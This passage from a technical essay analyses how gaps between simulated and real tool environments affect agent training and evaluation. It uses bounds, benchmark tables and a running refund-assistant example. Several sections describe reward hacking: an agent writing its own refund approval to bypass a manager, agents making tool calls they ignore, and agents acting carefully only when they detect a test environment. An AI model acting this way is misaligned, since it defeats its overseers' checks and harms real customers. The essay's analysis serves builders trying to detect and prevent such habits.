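The gap depends heavily on the policy. GPT-5 had the second-highest error rate in English and the lowest in Chinese, so a builder who compared these models only in English would have chosen the wrong one for Chinese customers. All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although there is far less Igbo text to train on, so poor comprehension is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

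These are differences between two test conditions, and the gap in production would depend on how many customers write in each language. If a fifth of them wrote in Chinese and the rest in English, an English-only test would overstate Qwen3-Next-80B's success rate by about 8 points and GPT-5's by 3.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested all four sources on 21 models by altering 199 short tool-use tasks in 22 ways, each based on a reported software failure or a published finding. Average accuracy fell by less than 5 points with altered observations, 10 to 20 with altered actions, about 30 with altered transitions and about 40 with altered rewards.

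This ranking depends on the chosen alterations as much as on the sources themselves. The altered observations were typing errors and rephrased text, which the models handled well, but a change of language, which is also an altered observation, raised GPT-5's error rate by 15 points. The altered transitions made the first tool call fail every time. If only 2% of first calls failed in production, a 30-point drop on those tasks would lower the overall score by 0.6 points. The "reward" alterations gave tools misleading names or descriptions of their speed and cost. They show that such labels easily mislead agents, but they don't measure the effect of a grader that rewards the wrong outcome.

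### How small differences add up

A long task gives a stand-in many chances to differ from the real service. The *total variation distance*, d, measures the difference on a single request. It is the share of probability that the two distributions of responses don't have in common. Suppose the real service answers a refund request with "succeeded" 97% of the time, "pending" 2% and an error 1%, while the stand-in answers "succeeded" 98% of the time and "pending" 2%. They have 97% + 2% = 99% in common, so d is 0.01.

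Two distributions at distance d can always be paired so that their random draws agree with probability 1 − d. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) lists this as a standard fact of probability. Paired this way, the draws of the two services in the example agree 99% of the time.

Now assume that the distance is at most d at every step, whatever has happened before. A "response" here includes any change to the stored data, because the grader may inspect that data. Both environments start in the same state and use the same reward rule.

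1. Run one policy in both environments, with the same random choices on its side. Its first call is the same in both.
2. The two responses agree with probability at least 1 − d.
3. If they agree, the policy has the same history in both environments and makes the same next call. The next responses again agree with probability at least 1 − d.
4. After T steps, the two rollouts are still identical with probability at least (1 − d)ᵀ.
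5. Identical rollouts earn the same reward. At worst, every rollout that has diverged succeeds in one environment and fails in the other.

The two success rates therefore differ by at most

1 − (1 − d)ᵀ

With d = 0.01 and T = 30, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percentage points, so a policy that succeeds on 80% of training tasks might succeed on only 54% of tasks in production.

| Largest difference per step (d) | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
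|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 point | 3 points | 10 points |
| 0.01 | 10 points | 26 points | 63 points |
| 0.05 | 40 points | 79 points | 99 points |

To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points over 30 steps, a builder would need d to be about 0.0017, or one differing response in nearly 600.

This bound is a close relative of the *simulation lemma*, a standard result that goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. The lemma limits the difference in a policy's total reward between two environments that are nearly the same. Its usual form has a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes each later reward count for less. If the environments differ only in their transitions and no step earns more than 1, the total rewards differ by at most

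γd / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, this limit is 99, although the largest possible total is 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the limit is so weak because the usual proof allows the environments to diverge by a further d at every step, even after they have nothing left in common. They instead track how much probability the two environments still have in common, which is at least (1 − d)ᵗ after t steps, as in the argument above. Their limit in the same example is about 50.

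They also show that no smaller limit is possible without further assumptions. In their worst case, one environment keeps giving a reward forever, while in the other, each step has a probability d of leading to a state with no reward and no way out. For the refund assistant, the equivalent would be a fake service that never ruins the task and a real one that has a 1% chance at each step of ruining it beyond repair.

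The policy that training selects may score up to 26 points too high with the fake, and a better policy may score up to 26 points too low. The selected policy could then be as much as 52 points worse in production than the best one available, which is twice the maximum error in a single score.

Real gaps are usually much smaller than the bound, because most differences don't ruin a task. An agent can retry after a timeout, and some differences help it while others hurt. If only one difference in ten affected the outcome, the 26 points would shrink to about 3. The value of d also has to cover the worst situation the policy could reach, even if most steps are much closer to production. A fake whose timestamps never match the shop's has d = 1, which makes the bound 100 points, but it might still train a good refund assistant.

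A builder could also make the opposite mistake and use the average error from old logs as d. Suppose the fake is perfect except for refunds on disputed payments, where it gives the wrong answer half the time. If 1% of the calls in the shop's logs are such refunds, the average error is 0.005. But d is 0.5, because the formula uses the worst-case error. If the policy learns to attempt these refunds until they make up 10% of its calls, it will get a wrong answer in 5% of all its calls.

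*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that accepts an average error, which must be taken over the situations and actions that the evaluated policy produces in the simulated environment. For success over T steps, the corresponding limit is T times the average error, because the chance of diverging at some step is at most the sum of the chances at each step. A policy that behaves like the employees in the log would have a limit of 30 × 0.5% = 15 points. The new policy would have a limit of 30 × 5% = 150 points, which guarantees nothing because two success rates can differ by at most 100 points.

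The builder therefore has to measure errors on the current policy's calls, and measure them again as training changes the policy. Collecting the calls is easy, but it is hard to find out how the real service would have answered each one in the same state.

### Checking imitations against real accounts

For *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built mock versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack to test office agents. Each mock keeps its data in a database. To check the mocks, the team sent requests to real accounts and recorded 169 request-response pairs. They compared the mocks' responses with these recordings at every level of nesting, looking at which fields were present, the type of each value, how empty lists appeared and what else changed after a write. They also wrote 328 automated tests.

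The team found 11 recurring classes of bug through the comparison and fixed all of them before testing any agents. In the most common class, the mock returned the complete record after a write, while the real service returned only a few fields. In the refund task, this bug would make `issue_refund` return the whole updated order, so the agent would have no reason to look the order up again. Other mocks returned an empty field where the real service left the field out, stored a fixed value where the real service calculates one, or changed the wrong data after a write. The team also documented 65 quirks of the real services.

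Many of these errors would be hard to find without a real account, since a programmer working from documentation may not know that a field disappears when it is empty. The mocks implement 189 of the 248 methods the real services offer, but there are only 169 recordings, so at least 20 implemented methods have no recording of their own. The automated tests check structure, so they can't distinguish a refunded total of 0 from a total of 40. Comparing the effects of writes should catch some such wrong values. The mocks also leave out rate limits, delays and simultaneous changes by other users.

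One remaining difference, a warning in the mocks that authentication was disabled, clearly affected an agent. GPT-5.4 stopped because of the warning in 39 attempts across 21 tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, one of the programs that connected models to the tools. In Codex, another such program, the same model saw the warning and carried on, a difference in behavior that comparing fields and data types wouldn't predict.

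*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) goes further in matching the conditions of each recorded call. The benchmark imitates personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and the workplace platform Lark. To build the imitations, people first wrote valid calls and ran them on real test accounts. A language model then altered these calls, for example by leaving out a required field or exceeding a limit, to produce error responses that ordinary logs rarely contain. From the collected calls and responses, a language model wrote a Python program for each tool.

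The researchers tested the imitation on 50 recorded interactions with Lark's 14 tools, half successful and half failed. Before each comparison, they worked out what data the real account must have held at the time and loaded it into the imitation.

The test has to compare how the real service and the fake respond to the same request q in the same state s, in the notation used earlier for replay. In the refund task, suppose a recording contains a second $40 refund on order 1182, which the shop refused because only $25 was left. If the test starts with a fresh order, a correct fake accepts the refund and the test wrongly reports a mismatch. A missing state can also hide an error. If the shop refused a refund because the payment was disputed, and the fake refuses it because the order doesn't exist there, both calls fail and the test counts them as a match.

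| Result on the 50 recordings | Built from recorded calls | Built from documentation only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on success or failure | 94% | 58% |
| Real successes that failed in the imitation | 2 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Real failures that succeeded in the imitation | 1 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Text similarity, on four measures | 0.74 to 0.87 | 0.21 to 0.32 |

The large difference between the two columns is a good reason to observe the real service. The version built from documentation often imposed restrictions that Lark doesn't have and rejected valid requests. It also returned generic errors where Lark returns specific codes.

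A 94% agreement rate is still far below what the error bound would require. Three disagreements in 50 calls give d = 0.06, which makes the bound over 30 steps 84 points. Even 50 matches out of 50 would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.17% would take about 1,750 calls from the policy being trained, with no mismatches.

Rebuilding the state also makes the test easier in two ways. First, researchers can reconstruct only the facts they can infer from a recording, so they may miss a hidden condition that the real service checks. Second, each comparison starts from correct data, whereas in a rollout the imitation has to continue from the data its earlier responses left behind, including any errors.

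### Measuring the score gap directly

Neither test measures G, because Li and colleagues didn't run their agents on the real services for comparison, and no agent chose the calls in the fidelity test by Wang and colleagues. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't confirm that simpler mocks would have produced different scores. Neither project trained an agent on its imitations and then tried it on the real applications, so the bugs they found may matter a great deal for training or hardly at all.

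To measure G, a builder has to run the same policy on the same tasks in both environments, with matching starting data. Dedicated test accounts on the real service make this possible for tools such as calendars and messages, where a practice action does little harm. At a success rate of around 70%, estimating the gap to within 5 percentage points takes about 650 rollouts in each environment. Fewer are enough if the policy tends to succeed and fail on the same tasks in both. Each measurement covers only one version of the policy, so it is worth repeating at several points in training to see whether the gap grows.

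Two experiments described earlier come close to this. Cheng and colleagues compared simulated travel tools with live ones, and Peng and colleagues compared an agent trained on replayed searches with one trained on real searches. The second design is more informative for training because it compares what the two agents learned.

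## How fidelity gaps distort what the agent learns

A gap between training and production changes an agent's habits only if it changes which attempts earn more than others. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's mean. If the grader wrongly deducts 0.2 from every attempt at the refund task, the mean also falls by 0.2 and every advantage stays the same. The policy learns what it would have learned with a correct grader, although its training score is 0.2 too low. If the grader instead deducts 0.2 only from attempts that look up the order a second time, the average error is smaller, but training now discourages the second lookup.

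An agent can develop five kinds of bad habit when a stand-in differs from the real service. It may exploit an error that earns reward, fail to learn a skill that the stand-in doesn't require, avoid valid actions that the stand-in can't handle, rely on conveniences that production lacks, or recognize the artificial environment and act differently in it.

To show a *training effect*, researchers have to train copies of a model in different environments and test them in the same one. Many studies instead test one trained agent in two environments. If the agent's scores differ, this *evaluation difference* shows that the fidelity gap affects scores, but not that training in the easier environment causes a bad habit.

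### Exploiting an error that pays

Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds on orders more than 30 days old. The real `issue_refund` checks the manager's decision, while the fake has an `approved` field and accepts whatever the agent writes there. If the agent asks for approval and waits for an answer, it sometimes runs out of turns and succeeds 70% of the time. If it sets `approved` to true without asking, it succeeds 95% of the time. Successful attempts of both kinds leave one correct refund in the database, so the grader can't distinguish them and training favors the shortcut. In production, the shop rejects the unapproved refund.

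*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines an imitation as exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another and the real environment reverses that order. In the example, the shortcut scores 25 points higher than the honest policy in the fake, but 70 points lower in the real shop. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, as it is for a language model. This doesn't mean that a particular training run will find the bad policy.

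An agent is most likely to learn a shortcut on hard tasks. If one attempt in 16 happens to find a shortcut and the other 15 fail, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If 12 of the 16 succeed, each success gets only +0.58.

The problem is older than language agents. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges monsters' fireballs, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent learned to move in a way that stopped the imitated monsters from shooting, but this didn't work in the real game. Making the imitation more random helped, because the agent could no longer rely on the same mistake.

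*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar effect with a language model that plays the customer. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter agent twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer both times. They set the customer model's temperature to 0.1 in one run, which makes its wording very predictable, and to 1.0 in the other, which gives more varied replies. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and learned faster.

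The researchers then tested both agents with a different model, GPT-4.1, simulating the customer. On retail tasks, the score of the agent trained with the predictable customer peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent's score held steady or rose, and eventually passed the first agent's. When DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer, the first agent's score did not decline, so a builder who tested only with the training simulator would have missed the problem.

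This is the clearest training effect linked to exploitation in a language agent, because the two runs differed only in the simulated customer's temperature. The cause of the decline is less certain. The researchers suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favorable replies from the simulator. It may instead have adapted to one style of conversation without gaining an improper advantage. The test customers were also simulated, so the size of the decline with real people is unknown.

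A reward for using tools can encourage agents to make calls whose results they ignore. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that call a search tool only because the procedure requires it, then guess the answer from memory. A stand-in search tool that often returns irrelevant results makes this worse, because an agent that ignores the results does better than one that trusts them. CacheRL's reward, which gives the answer less weight after a poor match, does little to penalize this habit.

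Learning to exploit one flaw may also change how an agent behaves elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites 2025 research in which training on low-stakes exploits led models to try new ones, and sometimes to behave harmfully in unrelated ways. A refund assistant that learned to write its own approvals might therefore try the same with discounts or address changes.

More realistic environments can still be exploited. *SimHack* (2026) warns that environments become harder to secure as they grow more complex and closer to real settings, and as models become more capable. Adding a real approval check to the fake would remove the shortcut in the example, but a fake with forty tools has many more rules to get wrong than one with three.

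### Skills the stand-in never demands

If the fake payment service never times out, an agent that can recover from a timeout earns no more reward than one that can't, so training gives it no incentive to learn recovery. It also has no incentive to learn to check that a refund arrived if the fake service reports "succeeded" only when that is true. Paging through results can go unpracticed too. A real shop might return ten orders at a time, but the automatically generated databases in ToolVerse hold only three to five records, so no search there needs a second page.

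Many builders also penalize long attempts, which can train away a useful habit that the model already had. Suppose each unnecessary call lowers the reward by 0.02, all 16 attempts refund the lamp correctly, and eight of them check the result. The attempts that check receive 0.98 and the others receive 1.00. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 for checking and +1 for not checking, as large as if the eight careful attempts had failed the task completely. Some training systems prevent many such cases by ignoring groups whose rewards differ too little.

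*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) provides the best comparison of training with and without faults. Meituan, a Chinese company, trained a 560-billion-parameter model with two kinds of noise: ambiguous or variable user behavior, and tools that failed or returned partial or inconsistent results. The company increased the noise gradually and kept every task solvable.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After training without noise | After training with noise |
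|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-bench with noise | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |

Training without noise improved noisy scores much less than clean ones. On τ²-bench, the clean score rose by 8.3 points and the noisy score by only 3.4. Training with noise added another 4.9 points to the noisy score without lowering the clean score. However, the table combines the effects of failed tools and difficult users, and the test noise probably resembled the training noise.

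AgentRobustBench, described earlier, is a narrower test that makes the agent's first tool call fail and checks whether the agent then makes the correct call. Zhou and colleagues report how far each model's accuracy falls from its clean score. Subtracting that drop from the clean score gives the model's accuracy after a failed call.

| Model and training | Clean tasks | After a failed first call |
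|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before → after clean reinforcement learning | 57.3% → 70.4% | 36.8% → 32.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before → after clean reinforcement learning | 51.8% → 62.8% | 34.4% → 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before → after clean reinforcement learning | 60.8% → 63.8% | 37.1% → 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before → after clean supervised fine-tuning | 60.8% → 59.8% | 37.1% → 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before → after reinforcement learning on altered tasks | 60.8% → 64.3% | 37.1% → 41.2% |

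Clean reinforcement learning improved all three models on clean tasks but didn't improve recovery in any of them. The small declines in performance after a failed call may be due to chance. The collapse after supervised fine-tuning is far too large for that, and probably happened because the model learned to copy examples in which no call failed. Since builders often use supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, the agent may already lack the habit of recovering from failed calls when it enters its training environment.

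Practice with one kind of difficulty can help an agent with another. The altered tasks in the last row contained typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading tool names, but no failed calls. The model trained on them still recovered from failed calls more often than the one trained on clean tasks, mainly because it gave up less. It made no second call in about 240 test cases, compared with 380 for the clean-trained model, which often suggested that the user try again later.

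The closest evidence for customer service comes from *Bench2Robust*, in which Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at Amazon injected nine kinds of fault into existing benchmarks, including timeouts, rate limits, changed schemas and responses with wrong values. They tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and 69 of the 70 combinations scored lower with faults, by up to 46.7 points. These differences were measured in evaluation under an extreme setting, in which each call had a 40% chance of a fault, up to five per task. Even when only 5% of calls had a fault, an untrained 4-billion-parameter model completed 53.2% of held-out retail tasks, compared with 64.3% without faults.

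Chen and colleagues then trained that model with faults. Under the extreme setting, its success on held-out tasks rose from 20.1% to 26.4%, with no loss on clean tasks. But the model also received written guidance during training about which failures tend to pass and which tools can replace one another, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the faults. Giving the untrained model the same guidance at test time raised its score much more, to 36.9%. Training and guidance together raised it to 40.8%. Some recovery skills may therefore take less work to add to the agent's instructions than to train.

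Comparing attempts with and without faults in the same group probably weakened the training. Each task had 16 attempts, eight without faults and eight with them. Suppose six of the attempts without faults succeed and two of the attempts with faults do. In the combined group, every success gets an advantage of +1, whether or not the agent had to recover from a fault. If the algorithm compared the eight attempts with faults only with one another, each recovery would get +1.73.

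Agents can also fail to learn when faults are too frequent. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter agent learned about equally well with random tool failures in up to 5% of calls. Even at 5%, 64% of 20-call attempts would include at least one failure. At high rates, the agent rarely completed a task, so it received too little reward to learn. The tests included no failures, so they show that moderate faults did no harm, but not that the agent learned to recover from them.

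Builders can base injected faults on observed ones. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool responses, of which 24,510 (about 14%) were errors. It sorted the errors into eight families and injected them at random into new training environments, keeping an altered task only if a recovery could be verified. The 14% is not a reliable estimate of how often production services fail, because an agent's own malformed calls can also cause errors.

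An unrealistic fault can teach the agent a new bad habit. In *Bench2Robust*, a call that times out never takes effect, so a retry can't repeat the action. The paper acknowledges this simplification and doesn't simulate requests that fail after taking partial effect. A real payment service may complete a refund and lose only the confirmation. Suppose the agent refunds the $25 rug in order 1182, the confirmation never arrives, and the agent tries again. The second refund also succeeds, because the $50 total is less than the $65 the customer paid. The agent should have looked up the order before retrying, but an environment in which retries are always safe rewards it for skipping that step. The fake payment service needs to time out sometimes before the refund takes effect and sometimes after, with the same message in both cases.

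### Valid actions the stand-in cannot answer

An agent can learn to avoid a sensible action if the mocked service handles it badly. Suppose a refund agent checks whether the customer has disputed the payment through a bank. The mock includes a tool for this check but has no data behind it, so every call returns an error. After the error, the agent sometimes wastes its remaining turns or gives up. When it skips the check, it issues the refund and earns the full reward, so training makes it check less often. In production, the same agent may refund a disputed payment that the bank is also returning, so the shop pays twice.

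Large generated environments are prone to this kind of fault because each new tool may need records that the other tools' databases don't contain. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* warns that an inconsistent database makes valid sequences of calls fail. The grader then marks correct solutions as failures, producing what the report calls "biased negative rewards". LongCat's builders add a new tool only when the data for everything it depends on already exists.

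Replaying a customer's recorded messages can have the same effect as a missing record. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on multi-turn conversations in which the customer's later messages are recorded. After each turn, a language model checks the agent's work against a list of requirements. If the agent misses an essential one, the rollout ends, because the customer's next recorded message might no longer make sense. An agent that asks an unexpected but useful question may therefore never learn where that question would have led.

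Failures in the training system can look like failures by the agent. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project in which a model wrote code to paint watercolors. When the rendering program timed out or the scoring program was unavailable, the attempt received a reward of 0, as if the painting were bad. The developer changed the system to exclude those attempts from the group.

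As with cache misses, leaving attempts out is safe only if the failures are random. If unusually complex code causes most of the rendering timeouts, the policy never learns that such code is a problem, even if it would also time out in production.

Avoidance is hard to reverse because a policy that no longer takes an action can't learn that the action now works. If the policy checks for disputes in 2% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 28% chance of containing a check. If it checks in 0.1% of attempts, the chance is 1.6%. A builder who repairs the tool late in training may therefore see no change in behavior and have to add examples or tasks that require the check.

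The evidence for this mechanism consists of builders' observations and a plausible account of how training works. None of these projects trained one agent with a broken tool and another with a working one, so the size of the effect is unknown. The unrecorded calls in Firefly's failed attempts, described earlier, fit this explanation but don't prove it.

### Conveniences that production lacks

A training task might be worded "refund $40 on order 1182". A real customer is more likely to write that the lamp for her sister's birthday arrived broken. The agent then has to find her account, look through her orders and decide which lamp she means. If the task always supplies the order number, the agent can earn the full reward by copying it, and searching for the order earns nothing extra.

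The company Turing tested agents in Calendar Gym, an environment where they schedule meetings with limited permissions and only a partial view of other people's calendars. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when tasks named explicit calendar identifiers, but only about 40% of the time when the same tasks used natural-language descriptions.

This is a very large difference in evaluation results, but it doesn't show that training on explicit identifiers causes the weakness. Finding the right calendar is an additional task, and an agent could be bad at it however it was trained. To find the cause, Turing would have to train one copy of an agent on explicit identifiers and another on descriptions, then test both on descriptions.

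Simulated customers can also make tasks easier for the agent than real people do. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It scored higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people.

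Differences in how simulators and people converse may explain this. Only 1.0% of turns by GPT-4o, one of the simulators, were short, compared with 29.0% of human turns. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, while people were polite in 15.3%. Simulators tended to give complete details at the start and to change their approach politely when something went wrong, whereas real customers complained. An agent serving a simulated customer therefore has less need to ask questions or deal with impatience.

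The researchers didn't train an agent, so the 14-point difference is a difference in evaluation scores. It is also the largest gap among the general-purpose simulators. Four models specially trained to imitate people gave scores below the human result, which the researchers attribute to poor instruction-following rather than greater realism. The participants were paid to play customers and had no money of their own at stake, so real customers might be even more difficult.

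The researchers used their findings to rewrite one simulator's prompt. Some features became more human, but the simulator's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The grader also often disagreed with people, who judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful and a third of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Better simulated customers alone would therefore not make the reward reliable.

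SynthAgent comes closer to showing a training effect. Its agent improved much more on retail tasks when the training instructions left out details it had to ask for. An agent that always receives complete instructions seems to learn little about getting information for itself.

*LOGIGEN* leaves tool names and internal identifiers out of its task descriptions, so the agent has to find the right records itself. But its environment turns raw database errors into structured messages that name the violated rule and give a hint. These messages help the agent correct itself during training. If the real service returns only "request failed", an agent that has learned to rely on the hints may not be able to recover.

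### Recognizing an artificial environment

An agent may also learn to behave differently in training and production. Suppose every customer in the fake shop is called "Test User", and the shop accepts approvals that the agent writes itself. The agent could learn to write its own approvals whenever it sees that name. In production, it would see real names and might ask the manager properly, so the shortcut would do no direct harm. But it would have had little practice at asking, and its training score would measure the wrong skill. It would be more dangerous for the agent to learn to be careful only when it sees "Test User", because it would then pass its tests and take shortcuts with real customers.

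Federico Cassano, who leads research on Cursor's coding model Composer 2, said in the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes figure out that it is in a fake environment, and that it "has different behaviors during RL than in production". It may then try tricks that have earned rewards in that environment. Cursor therefore makes its training environments resemble a user's computer as closely as possible.

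Cassano trains such models and gave a first-hand account, but offered no figures, examples or description of a test. The account doesn't show how often the behavior occurs or which features of the environment trigger it.

A simpler explanation is that the model responds to an ordinary difference in its input. Language models react to small changes in text, and a fake environment differs from a real one in many ways. One example is the authentication warning that stopped GPT-5.4 in the CLAWSBENCH tests, and a cautious agent might react to such a warning in a real company too. A policy can also learn to link "Test User" with a rewarded shortcut without any general concept of a fake environment, since reinforcement learning strengthens any connection between a visible feature and a successful action.

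A builder can test the two explanations by changing the signs of artificiality while keeping the tools, rules and tasks the same:

| Change to the fake shop | Result if the agent reacts to one feature | Result if the agent recognizes fakes more generally |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "Test User" with realistic names | The shortcut becomes rare | The shortcut may continue because of other signs |
| Keep realistic names and add a new sign, such as a notice that the shop is a simulation | Little change | The shortcut becomes common again |
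| Put the name "Test User" in an otherwise realistic copy of the shop | The shortcut becomes common | The shortcut may remain rare |

The shortcut has to work in every version, or the agent might change its behavior just because the shortcut fails. The test also has to use the finished policy without further training, which could teach it a new connection.

If the agent reacts only to the name, realistic names will solve the problem. If it has learned to combine many signs, removing one will do little, and it is better to correct the rule that rewards the shortcut. Correcting the rule also works when nobody can tell which explanation is right.

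### Why imitations still work, and which gaps are harmless

Despite these mechanisms, agents trained on imitations often improve elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with more than 5,000 simulated tools. Their system replays a recorded response when it has one and otherwise uses a language model to generate one. With 8,000 training examples, reinforcement learning improved on supervised fine-tuning by 8 points on τ²-bench, 10 on BFCL and 12 on ToolSandbox, another benchmark of tool use.

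These benchmarks also imitate real services, but their programs are separate from the training simulator, so the agent couldn't have gained these points just by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. Evidence from real services is scarcer, but Weblica's agents improved on live websites. The search agent Peng and colleagues trained with replayed calls also kept most of the gain from real calls.

A fake service with incorrect dispute rules can still teach an agent to choose a tool and use its response properly. One reason, which Tang and colleagues give for simulated tools, is that these skills don't depend on accurate answers.

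Random errors also do less damage than systematic ones. Suppose the correct way to handle a refund succeeds in 80% of attempts and a careless way in 40%. If the environment reverses each result with probability 10%, the measured success rates are 74% and 42%. The difference shrinks from 40 points to 32, so the policy needs more attempts to learn that the correct way is better, but it still learns this. In general, reversing each result with probability e multiplies the difference by 1 − 2e, so the careless way scores higher only if e exceeds one half.

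An error that affects only the correct method can make training favor the careless one. This happens if the fake service wrongly fails more than half of the correct method's attempts that should succeed, which lowers its measured success rate from 80% to below the careless method's 40%.

In Zhang and colleagues' work, both the simulated tools and the model that judged the agent made random errors. They found that assigning rewards to individual steps could amplify this noise and make training unstable. They therefore checked many detailed requirements but combined the results into a reward for the whole attempt.

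Several kinds of gap therefore seem fairly harmless:

- **Small differences in wording.** The models in AgentRobustBench coped well with typing errors and rephrased text, though this doesn't extend to a change of language.
- **Invented content that no decision depends on,** such as the wording of a product review.
- **Occasional random failures that affect all reasonable approaches equally.** A 5% failure rate did little harm to the small agent in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*.
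- **A constant error in the score.** It makes the training score misleading but leaves the comparison between attempts unchanged.

Whether a gap is harmless also depends on the task. An invented delivery date for the lamp matters only if the shop's refund rules depend on it.

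## Keeping data and side effects inside the training system

Builders create some fidelity gaps on purpose, by cutting an environment off from the outside world. They often call this keeping things "local", a word that covers three aims:

- **Local answers.** The environment answers the agent's calls from a copy on the trainer's own machines.
- **Private data.** Customers' records don't reach anyone their owner hasn't authorized.
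- **Contained actions.** The agent's emails, refunds and submitted forms stop inside the training system.

An environment can achieve any of these and fail at another, as four versions of the refund environment show.

| Refund environment | Local answers | Private data protected | Actions contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor trains on an unmasked copy of the shop's database, on machines with no internet access | Yes | No | Yes |
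| The shop trains on invented customers, but `send_email` uses its real mail server | Yes | Yes | No, and an invented address may belong to a stranger |
| The shop trains on real complaints, and the agent's only outside tool is a public search engine | No | No, because customers' details can end up in search queries | Yes |
| The shop trains on invented customers and reads live exchange rates | No | Yes | Yes |

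Hosting a search tool doesn't keep an agent's queries private if someone else hosts the search engine behind it. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) list privacy leakage among the problems of paid search services and build their own search tool instead. But that tool starts by sending the agent's query to a search engine, so whoever runs the engine still sees the query.

### Copies that answer in place of a live service

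A local copy stores a service's data rather than the recorded responses that replay uses. The environment computes a new answer from the data for each request, so an unusual request doesn't cause a cache miss.

For a travel service, the copy can be a database. The TravelPlanner benchmark, in which an agent plans trips within a budget, has about 3.8 million flight entries, along with hotels, restaurants and attractions. Its six tools only look things up, so the copy doesn't have to imitate bookings. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* used it because calls are fast and free. The default training run made five passes through 1,000 tasks, with eight attempts per task on each pass, for a total of 40,000 rollouts. If each rollout made 9.2 calls, the average in the project's example solutions, the run would make about 368,000 calls.

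A 7-billion-parameter model solved 0.1% of the test tasks before training, 19.7% after supervised fine-tuning and up to 62.8% after reinforcement learning. The test used the same database, so the result doesn't show how well the agent would plan a trip with today's flights.

For web search, the copy is an index of stored documents. It converts passages and queries to vectors, as Peng and colleagues' cache does with requests, and returns the passages closest to the query. The Search-R1 method (Jin and colleagues, 2025) searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia this way. Newer collections can be much broader, such as the one in *SearchMaster* (2026), which has about 15 million documents and 11 billion tokens (word fragments).

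An index can lack the document that answers a question. This is harder to notice than a cache miss because the search still returns the closest passages it has. Training may then reward guessing from memory, as with any search tool that returns irrelevant results. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found gaps of this kind in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many projects use. Correcting them improved agents more than switching between training algorithms did.

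Builders can reduce the problem by collecting documents for the training questions. For *MM-DeepResearch* (2026), a GPT model wrote several likely search queries, and the builders downloaded the resulting web pages in advance and added Wikipedia. This probably improves coverage, but it may make searching too easy because an unusually high share of the collected pages are useful.

### How much local search costs the agent

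Zhang and colleagues trained their InfoAgent model once with Search-R1's Wikipedia index and once with their own live tool. They tested the agent trained with the index using both tools on three sets of difficult research questions.

| Training tool | Test tool | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | Xbench-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia index | Wikipedia index | 1.0% | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Wikipedia index | Live tool | 6.7% | 14.3% | 33.0% |
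| Live tool | Live tool | 10.0% | 18.7% | 35.3% |

The last two rows compare differently trained agents on the same test, so they show the effect of training. Training with the live tool added 2.3 to 4.4 points. Giving the index-trained agent the live tool at test time raised its scores more, by 5.7 to 25 points, which suggests that it had learned to search better than its scores with the index showed.

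The agent trained on the Wikipedia index had also learned to give up sooner. On BrowseComp, it made 20 calls per question with the live tool, compared with 33.5 for the agent trained on that tool. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because extra searches in the Wikipedia index brought no extra reward. But their live tool also ranks passages and has a language model summarize them, so some of the difference may come from better summaries rather than live data.

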